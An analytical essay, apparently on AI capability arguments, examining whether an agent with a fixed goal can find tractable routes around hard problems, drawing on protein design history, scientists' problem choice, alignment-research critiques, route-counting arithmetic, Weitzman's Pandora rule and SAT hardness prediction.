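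He has since used this to argue against people who doubt that a superintelligence could design molecular machines. He says their style of reasoning would have led them in 2008 to rule out AlphaFold even more firmly. He allows that someone who had predicted both that AlphaFold would succeed and that a superintelligence would fail with special cases would now be worth listening to. But he doubts that anyone would have made that odd pair of predictions.

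This is a fair criticism of the sceptics' track record, but it's weaker evidence that the special cases are solvable. Natural proteins were the easier case in one respect, because AlphaFold could learn from families of related sequences, and a newly invented sequence has no relatives. AlphaFold also predicts shapes, while a molecular machine needs parts that grip, move and drive reactions. One person who replied to Yudkowsky made a similar point, that predicting how proteins fold when they interact was still a long way off. Whether those functions have tractable special cases is an empirical question that protein designers have worked on for decades.

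### What protein designers have achieved

In a short 1988 note, Drexler claimed prematurely that events had confirmed his argument. Chemists had designed a small protein, a four-helix bundle, from scratch, while the problem of predicting natural folds remained unsolved. The protein's measured stability was 22 kilocalories per mole, against 4 to 9 for typical natural proteins of that size. But Rie Tatsumi-Koga and Nobuyasu Koga, writing in the 2026 status report *Protein engineering*, say that designs from the late 1980s typically lacked a unique structure and shifted among loosely packed shapes.

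But designers did succeed before AlphaFold. By 2003, Baker's group had made a protein unlike any found in nature, according to *I think the only limit is our imagination*, an interview with him by Ireland (2026). By 2019 there were a great many such proteins, and Baker's account of them supports Drexler on almost every point. Nearly all random sequences fail to fold into a unique structure. Most designed proteins that bacteria can produce in soluble form stay folded at 95°C, a temperature at which most natural proteins unfold. And the available software could accurately predict the shapes of designed proteins when it was still unreliable for natural ones.

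Baker explains the difference by the size of the energy gaps involved. A protein settles into its lowest-energy shape, and the software's energy estimates were off by 1 or 2 kilocalories per mole. If a designer picks a sequence whose intended shape is 10 kilocalories per mole lower in energy than any alternative, the protein will fold correctly whether the true gap is 8 or 12. But making an existing protein bind its target five times more tightly by changing a single amino acid involves differences below 1 kilocalorie per mole, which are smaller than the software's errors. He concludes that large leaps can be easier than small ones. This explains how an agent with imprecise tools can succeed by choosing tasks with a wide margin for error.

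Even so, many designs fail to fold. In *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success*, Garcia, Dixit and Rocklin (2026) collected 614 designs from eleven studies published between 2012 and 2021, before deep learning became the dominant method in the field. They counted a design as successful if bacteria produced the protein and it dissolved, didn't clump and had roughly the right internal structure. Fewer than half succeeded, with rates ranging from 21% for barrels to 88% for one family of curved sheets.

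A protein must also do something useful once it folds. The simplest useful function is binding to a target, and the designer can choose the sequence but usually not the target. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* reports that older, physics-based methods generally had success rates below 1%, or even 0.01%, depending on the target. The 2022 study *Design of protein-binding proteins from the target structure alone* reported hundreds of binders for some targets, but fewer than ten out of 100,000 designs for two others.

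Newer tools do much better. The 2025 model *BoltzGen* produced strong binders for six of nine targets that didn't resemble any protein with a known bound structure, with at most 15 designs tested for each. *ProteoCraft* (2026) reports that most of its small proteins bound to PD-L1, a protein that tumours use to hold off the immune system. By contrast, *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* reports an independent test of another tool, in which short peptides aimed at the site where PD-L1 meets its partner showed no detectable binding. The tools differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that how hard a target is depends partly on which kind of molecule the designer is free to use.

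The least flattering results come from targets that somebody fixed in advance. One is GM2A, a protein involved in an inherited nerve disease, for which an earlier campaign of 30 designs had found nothing. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) describes a second campaign that found six fairly strong binders among 89 designs. (If that rate had held the first time, 30 designs would still have drawn a blank about one time in eight, so the earlier failure didn't show much.)

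*Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs* (Kosonocky, Abel and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with a tougher test. Twenty-eight teams designed proteins to recognise CD20, which sits on the surface of lymphoma cells. The organisers built the designs into receptors on human immune cells and checked whether the cells multiplied when they met CD20. The teams' success rates ranged from 0.6% to 38.4%. Even this target wasn't chosen at random. The organisers knew beforehand that the task was possible, at a success rate of about one in a thousand, and they advise anyone planning such a contest to choose a doable task.

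Besides binding, an enzyme must hold several atoms in exactly the right places during a reaction. In 2019 Baker thought it was very difficult to compute how sequence changes affect enzyme activity. *ИИ против болезни Альцгеймера* (2026) reports that his laboratory has since designed proteases, enzymes that cut other proteins at a chosen point. Most designs of the first kind, based on a yeast enzyme, didn't work. Early designs of a second kind, which use a zinc atom, were often weak. The designers then specified the position of a water molecule that takes part in the reaction, and nearly all of the new designs were active.

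| Task | Designs tested | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold roughly as intended (2012–2021) | 614 | 269 | 44% |
| Bind PD-L1 | 35 | 29 | 83% |
| Bind GM2A fairly strongly | 89 | 6 | 6.7% |
| Make immune cells multiply on meeting CD20 | 12,000 | 707 | 5.9% |
| Cut a protein (yeast-type protease) | 69 | 13 | 19% |
| Cut a protein (zinc protease, water position specified) | 38 | 35 | 92% |

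The spread between the rows is more informative than their order, because the rows use different standards of success. With broadly similar tools, the success rate varies more than tenfold across tasks, so someone free to choose tasks would do far better than someone who had to take whichever came up.

Several functions remain hard to design. *Bridging Algorithms and Biocatalysis*, a 2026 review, says that designed enzymes tend to be less efficient than natural ones and that design works best for reactions researchers already understand well. One exception is a set of designed zinc enzymes that reached a catalytic efficiency of 53,000 per molar per second without any rounds of mutation and selection, according to *ИИ впервые спроектировал работающие ферменты с нуля* (2026). But one of the most active zinc proteases was not selective enough in what it cut.

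Another review, *Protein Design Enters the Artificial Intelligence Era*, lists proteins that must move between several shapes among the main unsolved challenges. Baker had given a reason to expect this difficulty. Many biological switches are finely balanced between two states so that a small signal can tip them, and the software is worst at computing small energy differences. In September 2026 he told Ireland that his field was on the cusp of designing machines that burn fuel to do work. He also offered what amounts to advice about which problems to choose, saying that design probably won't beat nature at anything evolution has spent a billion years optimising, and that it does better where there was no such pressure.

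The tools are improving quickly. In October 2026 Baker's institute released a model that it says has five to ten times the success rate of earlier models (UW Medicine, *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design*, 2026). The figure comes from computational benchmarks, so it may not carry over to the laboratory.

This mostly supports Drexler's central claim. Designers made proteins that fold well over a decade before anyone could reliably predict how natural proteins fold, by choosing sequences with wide margins, as he had said they would. Designing for function went differently, because high success rates for binders came after AlphaFold and partly because of it. BindCraft, the tool that failed on the PD-L1 site, adjusts a sequence until AlphaFold2 confidently predicts that it will bind, as *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* explains. So engineers avoided the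 problem of predicting natural folds for a while, then gained a great deal once scientists had solved it. After 45 years, the first of the three steps in Drexler's larger programme is largely complete, the second has barely begun and the third is still a proposal. He had warned that it would be foolish to underestimate the time required.

### Changing the problem

A protein engineer changes only the answer, but Gwern makes the more general claim that an agent facing a hard problem can often change the problem or its surroundings. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, so the owner paints lines or sticks barcodes on the floor, and the robot no longer needs the skill it lacked. A self-driving car can carry laser sensors that would only distract a human driver. Gwern also quotes the computer scientists Richard Lipton and Kenneth Regan, who describe the same habit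 in their field. They point out that an exact forecast of tomorrow's weather is useless if it takes a week to compute, so people ask for a less exact answer or use a method that is sometimes wrong.

The boldest statement of this idea is a line usually credited to the mathematician John von Neumann: we shall predict all stable processes, and "all processes that are unstable we shall control." Gwern notes that the wording comes from the physicist Freeman Dyson's summary of a lecture on weather given around 1950, and that von Neumann may never have said exactly this.

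Lazygraduatestudent, a Reddit user who studies complexity theory, challenged Gwern on this point in a discussion of his essay around 2016. The student accepted the standard caveats about worst cases and constant factors, but replied that many problems are hard in practice as well as in theory. Chaotic systems are examples, and politics might be another, because it may be impossible to predict accurately how the world will respond to an AI's manoeuvres. Gwern answered with von Neumann's line, and added that if an AI can't control a chaotic system, people can hardly use that system to protect themselves from the AI. The student disagreed, saying that some problems, such as playing perfect Go, are intractable without being unstable, and that hard problems "come up very naturally, and can't always be circumvented."

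Gwern's example was the weather, which is natural and chaotic. He said we can plan around the part we can predict and perhaps control the rest. He is right about planning, and forecasts have improved greatly. But chaos makes each further improvement harder, because small errors in the initial measurements grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, extending a forecast by ten days requires measurements 32 times as precise. The barrier is mainly our imprecise knowledge of the initial conditions, so it would remain even if P equalled NP.

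The second half is less secure. Control doesn't always require long-range prediction. Someone can balance a broom on her palm without knowing where it will be in a minute, because small, frequent corrections keep it upright. But she can see the broom clearly and push it hard enough. Nobody has sensors or engines powerful enough to do the same with a hurricane, and three-quarters of a century after von Neumann's lecture, nobody can steer one. Instead, people choose goals and methods that depend less on the weather, such as growing tomatoes under glass.

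Another commenter suggested that cryptography is misleading because cryptographers design their problems to be unsolvable, and natural problems are rarely so hard. lazygraduatestudent thought this was backwards. A cipher has to be hard for an eavesdropper to break but easy for anyone with the key to read, which rules out most of the very hardest problems, and natural problems have no such restriction. lazygraduatestudent listed flight scheduling, theorem proving, finding bugs in software and protein folding as natural problems that are hard in both theory and practice.

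Ten years later, that list seems to support Gwern more than the student. Machines now predict the shapes of most natural proteins and prove theorems that specialists could not. The student would reply, correctly, that nobody has solved either problem in general. When the other commenter objected that an airline doesn't need the best possible timetable, the student agreed that computers would schedule better than people and maintained only that their timetables would be very far from optimal. By then the two sides hardly disagreed, since the student was denying that an AI would be omnipotent and Gwern had never claimed it would be.

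Only the student's claim that some hard problems can't be avoided survives, but the list doesn't establish it because it contains tasks rather than goals. For example, an airline's goal is profit, and an optimal timetable is one of many ways to increase it. Showing that an agent can't avoid a hard problem requires naming the agent's goal and showing that every route to it contains that problem.

This is why the reply depends most on premise 3. If a goal has only one route, it doesn't matter how well the agent chooses or how easily it can tell good routes from bad. A weakness in premise 4 is easier to repair. An agent that can't tell which routes are tractable can try many of them, as protein designers did when they tested 100,000 sequences to find a handful of binders, as long as it gets more than one attempt and loses little by failing. Greater ability may also uncover unnoticed routes,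 but it can't add routes that the goal itself rules out. "Some protein that folds predictably" may leave 10^600 candidates. "A protein that binds this target" leaves far fewer, and "an enzyme that cuts this protein inside a living cell and nothing else" leaves fewer still. The reply is therefore strong for an agent with loosely specified goals, and each further condition for success weakens it.

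## What human researchers do when a problem is too hard

The route-choice reply assumes that a capable agent would handle hard problems much as people do. Scientists are the natural comparison because they constantly face hard problems and still produce results. But some of their ways of coping would be useless to an agent that has to reach one particular goal.

### Three responses

A researcher who finds a problem too hard can look for another route to the same goal. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Gardner syndrome, an inherited disease that causes growths in the colon. The genes that geneticists first suspected had only weak links to the disease. Still looking for the genetic cause, they searched more widely, and in 1991 they discovered that mutations in a gene called APC were responsible.

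A researcher can also settle for a weaker version of the goal. *Computational foundations of the human world* (Hamilton, Yadav et al., 2026) describes a model that treats governing as a satisfiability problem, in which a society looks for decisions that meet a long list of constraints. Meeting every constraint may be intractable, so the modellers score each form of government by the fraction it meets. Partial success may be good enough for a government that meets 95% of the demands on it, but it is useless for a bridge, which has to span the whole river.

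A researcher can also take up a different goal. In 1816 a friend suggested that the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss compete for the Paris Academy's prize for proving Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Gauss replied that the theorem held little interest for him, since he could easily invent many statements that nobody could prove or disprove. He worked on other problems, with great success.

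Of the three responses, only changing the route keeps the goal the same. But all three can lead to a publication, so we can't tell from a list of scientific successes which response produced each one.

### Medawar, Kuhn and Hamming

The biologist Peter Medawar called research "the art of the soluble", and used the phrase as the title of a 1967 book. He thought that nobody admires a scientist for failing at a problem beyond his competence, and that good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve. This is advice about which goals to have, so a scientist who follows it will drop an important problem that looks insoluble and move to the next most important one.

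In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that whole fields favor problems they expect to be solvable. Most scientists, he wrote, spend their careers on puzzles, by which he meant problems that their field's shared theory gives them reason to think have a solution. They tend to leave other problems to other disciplines or dismiss them as not worth the time. Kuhn remarked that the really pressing problems, such as a cure for cancer or a lasting peace, are often not puzzles, because they may have no solution. He thought this selection effect was one reason science seems to progress so fast.

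In Kuhn's account, a field picks problems it expects to be solvable. Once a scientist has taken one on, she can't easily redefine it, and colleagues will blame her rather than the theory if she fails. If the problem proves too hard, she has to look for another route.

In *You and Your Research* (Hamming, 2008), the transcript of a 1986 talk, the mathematician Richard Hamming asked why so few scientists make significant contributions. His best-known answer is that most of them don't work on important problems. He counted a problem as important only if the scientist had a "reasonable attack" on it, however large the consequences of solving it. He said that he and his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, and that these weren't important problems because nobody had a way to attack them.

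So Hamming, like Medawar, is mostly describing a choice of goals. But he also describes how scientists can postpone goals without giving them up, which Medawar leaves out. According to a later summary of the talk, also called *You and Your Research*, he estimated that most great scientists keep 10 to 20 major problems in mind. They work on something else until a new idea offers a way into one of them, then drop everything and pursue it. (This doesn't quite fit his definition, by which a problem still waiting for an attack shouldn't yet count as important.) An agent with a fixed goal could also postpone it this way if it had time to wait.

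### Choosing subgoals to save planning

These accounts rest on their authors' experience and reading. Experiments have studied how people choose routes to a goal that somebody else has set, but they used much smaller problems.

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, proposed that people break tasks into parts to reduce the planning required. Suppose you want to walk from work to the post office for the first time. You could work out the best route from scratch, or go by way of a café that you know how to reach and know is near the post office. The café route may be longer, but it takes less planning. In their model, a plan's score falls by one for every step of the journey and by one for every step of the search that found it, so a subgoal like the café is worth using if it saves more search steps than it adds walking steps.

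They tested this on 806 people, each of whom learned to find their way around one of 30 networks of eight places. During a trip, the screen showed only the connections from the current place, so people had to plan from memory. After 30 such trips, they answered questions about which places they would use as subgoals.

Among the theories that derive subgoals from some purpose they serve, the planning-cost model best predicted people's answers. A simpler rule, choosing places that lie on many of the shortest paths between other places, predicted them even better and usually gives the same subgoals as the planning-cost model. People who chose subgoals more often also took somewhat shorter paths (a correlation of −0.29), but the link to behaviour was modest. When several shortest paths were available, people had taken one through the place they later named as a subgoal 75.4% of the time, compared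 with 70.5% for a random choice among those paths.

This does show people changing routes while the goal stays fixed. But every network was connected, so every trip was possible and the only difficulty was the effort of planning it. Nobody in the experiment had to find the one route that works among many that don't, as an agent facing intractable subproblems must. Correa and colleagues also point out that finding the best set of subgoals by brute force takes more computation than solving the task. Even the simpler rule takes a lot of computation to apply exactly, and how people approximate it remains an open question.

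*A space of goals*, a paper on agents with limited information, discusses "aiming off", a technique walkers use in poor visibility. A walker who wants to reach a bridge in fog deliberately aims well to the left of it, so that when she meets the river, she knows to turn right. If she aimed straight at the bridge and missed, she wouldn't know which way to turn. The indirect route is longer but needs less accurate navigation.

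People may also cope by sticking to easy cases of a hard problem. Hamilton and colleagues recount an argument from cognitive science that everyday planning and reasoning often correspond to NP-hard problems, and that people manage them by keeping to tractable cases, where some feature of the task stays small. For example, planning dinner for four is easy even if the general problem, with any number of guests and any set of allergies, is hard. This approach works as long as the goals people have to meet fall within the easy cases.

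### Why important genes go unstudied

When scientists can choose what to study, ease seems to influence their choice strongly. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, tried to predict how many papers biologists had published on each human gene. They used 430 physical, chemical and biological features, such as the gene's length and the amount of its protein in cells. For 12,948 genes with complete data, their predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.64 with the true one. Just 15 of the features did almost as well (0.61), and researchers had already suspected all 15 of affecting how easy a gene is to study by traditional methods. When the model also included the number of papers on the matching genes in laboratory animals, the correlation rose to 0.87.

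Past research also influences which genes get studied. The 16% of genes that had appeared in the literature by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. Importance had some influence too. The most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as others to show certain genetic signs of importance, but they received about thirteen times as much attention as the least-studied genes. Stoeger and colleagues estimated that, at the current rate, biologists would need at least five more decades to study every gene properly.

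These are correlations, and a gene that is easy to study may also be a sensible gene to study first. In a follow-up, *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024) looked for the point at which scientists drop neglected genes, using experiments that test thousands of genes at once. In 148 studies of gene activity, 18,295 genes had responded in at least one experiment, but the titles and abstracts named only 161 of them. The small number means little by itself, since no abstract could list thousands of genes, but those 161 were far better studied than the rest, even though the experiments had turned up obscure genes about as often as familiar ones.

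So the scientists had found the neglected genes but chosen to write about others. Practical convenience probably explains this choice better than fear of being ignored. One of the best predictors of whether a gene reached the title or abstract was whether a widely used catalogue stocked a ready-made piece of DNA for working on it. Fear is a poor explanation because, since 2001, papers on a single less popular gene have tended to collect more citations than papers on a single popular one, although Richardson and colleagues found no such benefit for the large-scale experiments.

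*COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* (2020) found that, early in the pandemic, scientists studying COVID-19 passed over genes that large-scale experiments had flagged, unless biologists had already studied those genes a lot for other reasons. This suggests that an urgent goal from outside science doesn't by itself make researchers leave familiar routes. It doesn't show that their choice was a mistake, because it was too early to know which genes mattered.

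### When a good result stops the search

The *streetlight effect* is people's tendency to search where data already exist, even if what they want is probably somewhere else. It is named after the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Hoelzemann and colleagues show that the effect can occur even when everyone is rational.

In their model, several people choose among projects of unknown value in two rounds. Everyone sees the results of the first round before the second begins, and anyone may copy a successful project and receive its full value. In one example with five people and five projects, each project has a 70% chance of being worth nothing, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. If the people know nothing else, they each try a different project in the first round and earn an average of about 14.6 each over the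 two rounds.

Now suppose that everyone learns at the start that one particular project is worth 6. Choosing it twice earns 12. Someone who tries an unknown project alone can expect 3.6 in the first round and 7.8 in the second, when she can fall back on the 6 if she has found nothing better. That comes to 11.4, so she is better off with the known project, and so is everyone else. Nobody explores, so nobody finds a project worth 15. If everyone had explored, they would have averaged about 14.9.

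In an online experiment, 180 people played a similar game over 720 rounds, looking for gems hidden in five mountains. When the players learned the location of a medium-value gem at the start, groups earned about 5% less than with no information, and their chance of finding the most valuable gem fell by 56%. The effect disappeared when only one player could profit from each mountain.

Hoelzemann and colleagues found a similar pattern in medical genetics, using data on 3,864 diseases. If scientists had found a moderately promising gene for a disease before 2000, a later major breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely than if all the early candidates had been poor. Hoelzemann and colleagues contrast Gardner syndrome with Tangier disease, a rare cholesterol disorder. A 1982 study found a moderate link between Tangier disease and one gene, which held researchers' attention until somebody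 found the true cause in 1999. The paper hasn't been peer-reviewed, and it measures breakthroughs with a database score that partly reflects attention, because the score depends partly on how many sources support a gene.

Scientists in this position settle for a weaker version of the goal because a moderate success is available. But this trap arises only when several of them are searching. Each would like the others to explore, and nobody gets credit for what others learn from her failures. A single agent that controlled all five searchers would tell them to explore, because exploring is worth 14.9 and settling is worth 12. A unified agent therefore needn't share this human weakness, though a group of separate AI systems might.

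### Wentworth's charge against alignment research

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. In a 2024 post, *The Field of AI Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that most of the field was working on easy problems instead of the ones likely to decide whether humanity survives. He thought the field rewarded people for doing this.

His main explanation is a selection effect, which he illustrates with two invented newcomers. Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors people would use to check. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob works on having AIs debate each other in front of a human judge. He soon gets some small results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. His output is easy to see, even though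 it is hard to measure whether it makes AI safer. When this happens to enough researchers, most of the field ends up working on easy problems, whether or not they matter.

Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. Carol, a third newcomer, glimpses the hardest part of Alice's problem, sees no way to approach it, and turns back to something easier almost by reflex. She then justifies the switch, perhaps by saying that the easier version will be useful progress or that future AIs will handle the rest. He proposes recruiting people with the technical knowledge of a physicist who has finished a doctorate, because he says they tend to see ways to start on problems where others see none.

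In the post, Wentworth assumes that the field is in this state and refers readers to earlier arguments for it. These include a survey by Nate Soares of research plans that Soares thinks neglect the danger that an AI's good behaviour won't survive a sudden jump in its abilities. Wentworth also concedes that under his selection model the easy problems might turn out to be the right ones.

Several replies build on that concession. One later reviewer said that much of the supposed streetlighting was correct prioritisation by tractability, which is Medawar's view. Another reader pointed out that theorists disagree about which problems are hard and important, so most of them must be wrong, and someone who refuses to be distracted may spend years on a problem that doesn't matter. He guessed that such stubbornness had done as much harm in alignment as streetlighting. A reviewer who liked the post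 doubted that a field should aim at one big problem, because people with good taste can do excellent work by following their curiosity. MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, objected to Wentworth's picture of the typical recruit as an ordinary undergraduate, since only about 20% of its recent participants were undergraduates.

Neither side offers much evidence about how often researchers choose badly. Wentworth's selection model is plausible, and the gene studies found a similar effect in a field where people can count the neglected problems. But the model doesn't establish that the neglected problems in alignment are solvable, and Alice was right to leave if they aren't.

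### What a fixed goal rules out

Alice's funders may regard her move to policy as a success, because a scientist can change her goal and still have a good career. But for an agent with a fixed goal, succeeding at something else doesn't count as success.

Suppose 100 scientists each get stuck on a problem. Fifteen solve it by another route, 25 publish a weaker result, 50 switch to a different problem and solve that, and ten get no result. Ninety therefore have a result. An agent that needed the original results would count only 15 successes, or 40 if the weaker versions were good enough. The first premise of the route-choice reply is that agents pursuing goals picked the easy instances we observe. This is true of all 90, but 50 of them did it by picking new goals, so their success is little evidence about an agent that can't change its goal.

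However, 15% may be too low for such an agent. The 50 who switched had little reason to stay, and some would have found another route if they had kept looking. People give up early when they lose little by it. The record of science therefore overstates how often people solve the problems they began with, but it doesn't show that the problems they dropped were intractable.

Whether Alice abandoned her goal also depends on how we describe it. She did if the goal was to solve the problem of tampered sensors, but if it was to make AI less dangerous, policy work is another route to it. Drexler's protein engineers likewise set aside predicting natural folds because they wanted molecular machines and had a way around that problem. An agent with a fixed final goal can be just as flexible about its subgoals. So the comparison with scientists works well for subproblems the agent can replace, but poorly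 for the final goal and any subproblem it can't be achieved without.

The best reason to think this still underrates changing goals is that fields often reach an abandoned goal through work on something else. In the letter declining to work on Fermat's Last Theorem, Gauss said that if he managed to extend number theory as he hoped, the theorem would be one of the least interesting consequences. In the 1980s mathematicians showed that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, which others had been studying out of interest in the curves themselves. Andrew Wiles, who wanted to prove the theorem, then proved enough of that conjecture to do so, and his proof was complete by 1994.

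One reply to Wentworth makes the same point about AI. For years, many specialists in language and vision dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching, not progress towards real understanding, and early papers on making the networks bigger attracted little interest. Those papers now look like some of the most important in the field. *What just happened?*, an essay on the recent history of alignment research, describes a less happy case, in which researchers who set out to make AI safer did a good deal to make it more capable.

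An agent could benefit from such accidents by exploring widely and watching for connections to its goal, as Hamming's great scientists did, but it couldn't rely on them. Stories about abandoned goals that somebody later reached are a selected sample, because few people tell the story of a goal that everyone abandoned for good. They are also a poor guide to timing, since Fermat's theorem took more than 350 years to prove. Mathematicians had spent far longer trying to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compasses. In 1882, work on other questions settled that problem too, with a proof that the construction is impossible.

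## Finding a tractable route and what the search costs

The route-choice reply rests on the assumption that an agent with a fixed goal can find a tractable route to it. At least one such route must exist, and the agent must be able to identify it without using more resources than the goal justifies. Simple arithmetic helps with the first condition. The second depends on how well anyone can recognise a hard problem before trying to solve it.

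### Counting routes

The earlier example, with five subproblems per route, follows from a general formula. If a goal has n routes of k subproblems each, and each subproblem is tractable with probability p, independently of the others, then a single route is tractable with probability p^k. The chance that at least one route is tractable is

1 − (1 − p^k)^n.

If p is 0.5 and k is 10, a single route has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being tractable. The chance that at least one route is tractable is about 9% with 100 routes, 62% with 1,000 and 99% with 5,000.

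The length of the routes matters more than their number. For an even chance of success, the agent in this example needs about 710 routes. Each extra subproblem per route doubles that figure, so with 20 subproblems per route it needs about 730,000. If greater ability raises p from 0.5 to 0.6, the agent's chance of success with 100 routes rises from 9% to 45%. This counts against the claim that a little more ability brings only a little more success, at least for goals with long routes. But nobody knows p or k for a goal like curing ageing, so we can't use the formula to tell whether such a goal is reachable.

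Independence is the least realistic assumption, since routes to the same goal often fail for the same reason. The table compares independent routes with two kinds of correlation. In the "common obstacle" column, something has a 50% chance of blocking every route, and otherwise each route's chance of success doubles to 1 in 512. In the "easy or hard field" column, p is the same for every subproblem and is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2.

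| Routes | Independent | Common obstacle | Easy or hard field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 9% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 43% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 50% | 50% |

The common obstacle can only hurt, and it hurts most when there are many routes. The last column is more surprising, because correlation helps the agent that has only 100 routes. Easy subproblems now come together, so whole routes of them are common in an easy field. But further routes then add almost nothing until the agent has millions of them, because a route in a hard field has only about 1 chance in 10 million. With a common obstacle, the chance of success can never exceed 50%, however many routes the agent adds. (A subproblem that lies on every route is the extreme case.)

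Something similar happens when a language model attempts the same task many times. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave three models 32 attempts at each of 189 command-line tasks, such as configuring a system or repairing a code repository. On the harder of two task sets, the small model Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 21.6% of its attempts. If every attempt at every task had a 21.6% chance of success, the model would be expected to solve 99.96% of the tasks at least once. It solved 56.2%. The attempts were independent, but the tasks differed in difficulty, so a model that has failed a task 31 times will probably fail it again.

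Suvarna and colleagues also tested whether models could identify successful attempts. On the easier set, Qwen3.5-9B solved 85.0% of the tasks at least once in 32 attempts, but when it had to pick the attempt most likely to have worked, it picked a correct one on only 54.2% of tasks. GLM-5.2, a much stronger model, picked a correct one from the same attempts on 64.6%. An agent may therefore produce a working solution but fail to identify it, unless success is easy to check, as it is for a proof in Lean.

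### Weitzman's rule

In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out the best way to search among uncertain options when investigating them costs something. *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015) describes his problem as one in which an agent called Pandora faces several closed boxes with prizes of unknown value. She can pay a known cost to open a box, and she keeps the best prize she finds. Here a box stands for a route, and opening it means doing the work needed to find out whether the route succeeds.

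Weitzman's rule gives each box an index, called its reservation value. This is the prize Pandora would already need to hold to be indifferent between opening the box and stopping. Suppose a route costs c to try and yields a prize R with probability p, and otherwise nothing. If she already holds a prize z, trying the route improves her position by R − z with probability p. The expected improvement, p(R − z), equals the cost c when

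z = R − c/p.

Pandora opens the box with the highest index first. *Feasible Search Behavior* (2026) restates her stopping rule, which is to stop when her best prize exceeds the index of every unopened box. If a box's index is negative, trying the route it represents loses more than it gains on average, so she shouldn't try it.

Suppose route A has a prize of 100, a 50% chance of success and a cost of 10, which gives it an index of 80. Route B has the same prize but a 10% chance of success and a cost of 1, which gives it an index of 90, so B comes first. Trying B first is worth 10 − 1 = 9, plus a 90% chance of going on to A, which is worth 40, for a total of 45. Trying A first is worth 40, plus a 50% chance of going on to B, which is worth 9, for a total of 44.5.

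The difference is small here, but it grows with the number of low-cost long shots. With ten, trying all of them first is worth about 72.6, against 69.3 for starting with the safer route. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) discusses a more surprising example, in which the box with the higher expected prize and the lower cost should still be opened second. Pandora can discard a poor prize, so she should care more about how good a box might be than about its average.

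The rule also shows a cost that the counting model omits. An agent with 5,000 independent routes, each with 1 chance in 1,024 of being tractable, almost certainly has a tractable one, but on average it will investigate about 1,000 routes before it finds one. The search is worth doing only if each investigation costs less than 1/1,024 of the prize. The agent can reduce this cost by investigating a route's subproblems one at a time and dropping the route at the first intractable subproblem. When p is 0.5, it then examines about two subproblems per route instead of ten.

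Weitzman assumed that the prizes are independent and that Pandora knows the odds, as *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) notes. If the prizes are correlated, one failure changes the prospects of the other boxes. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) adapts the rule by recalculating the indices after each opening. An agent can also sometimes commit to a route without investigating it. *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) explains that simple rankings are then no longer optimal, because the best order for two boxes may depend on what was in a third. Finding the best plan is also hard in this case, but the better of two simple policies, following Weitzman's rule or taking the most promising box without opening it, yields at least half of what the best plan would.

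So planning the search reasonably well is easy, though planning it perfectly may be intractable. Not knowing the odds is probably the bigger problem in practice. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) tested a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on 100 versions of Pandora's problem with three boxes. The model followed the optimal policy 94% of the time when the prompt stated the odds and it could reason before answering, but seldom when the prompt left out the odds.

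### Signs of hardness

The best-known visible sign of hardness is the ratio of clauses to variables in random 3-SAT, where a formula has a fixed number of variables and its conditions, called clauses, are drawn at random. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) plots how many decisions a solver needs as clauses are added to formulas with 75 variables. The median rises to a peak near 4.26 clauses per variable and then falls. Large formulas almost always have a solution below about the same ratio and almost never have one above it.

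When a formula has few clauses, most guesses lead to a solution, and when it has many, a wrong guess soon produces a contradiction. Near the critical ratio, solutions are rare or absent, and a solver can follow a wrong guess for a long time before reaching a contradiction. According to *Statistical Physics of Hard Optimization Problems* (2008), some computer scientists in the 1980s thought NP-complete problems might be easy on average, but the discovery of these hard formulas put an end to that idea.

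An agent could use the ratio to avoid hard formulas, but only for this kind of random formula and this kind of solver. *Phase Transitions in Knowledge Compilation* (2011) reports that when the task is to count solutions instead of finding one, the peak in difficulty moves to 1.2 clauses per variable for one algorithm and 1.5 for another. *Phase Transitions and all that* gives a more serious counterexample. Random formulas built from XOR clauses, a different type, have the same kind of sharp transition, yet the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations solves them all efficiently. An agent that used the transition to predict difficulty would avoid these formulas unnecessarily.

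Statistical models that use many signs at once do much better. In *Algorithm Runtime Prediction*, Hutter, Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2012) trained such models to predict how long a solver would take on a new instance. For SAT they used 138 features, from simple counts of clauses and variables to the results of brief trial runs. On a mixture of formulas from solver competitions, one solver's running times varied by a factor of almost a million, and the best model's predictions were typically off by a factor of less than three.

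Accuracy varied considerably across the 35 collections of instances. For one commercial solver on a diverse set of planning and allocation problems, the typical error was a factor of about 15. Hutter and colleagues trained and tested the models on the same kinds of instances, so the results don't show how accurate the models would be on an unfamiliar kind of problem. They also stopped any run that reached an hour and recorded its time as one hour, so the models couldn't learn to distinguish an instance that needed two hours from one that needed billions of years.

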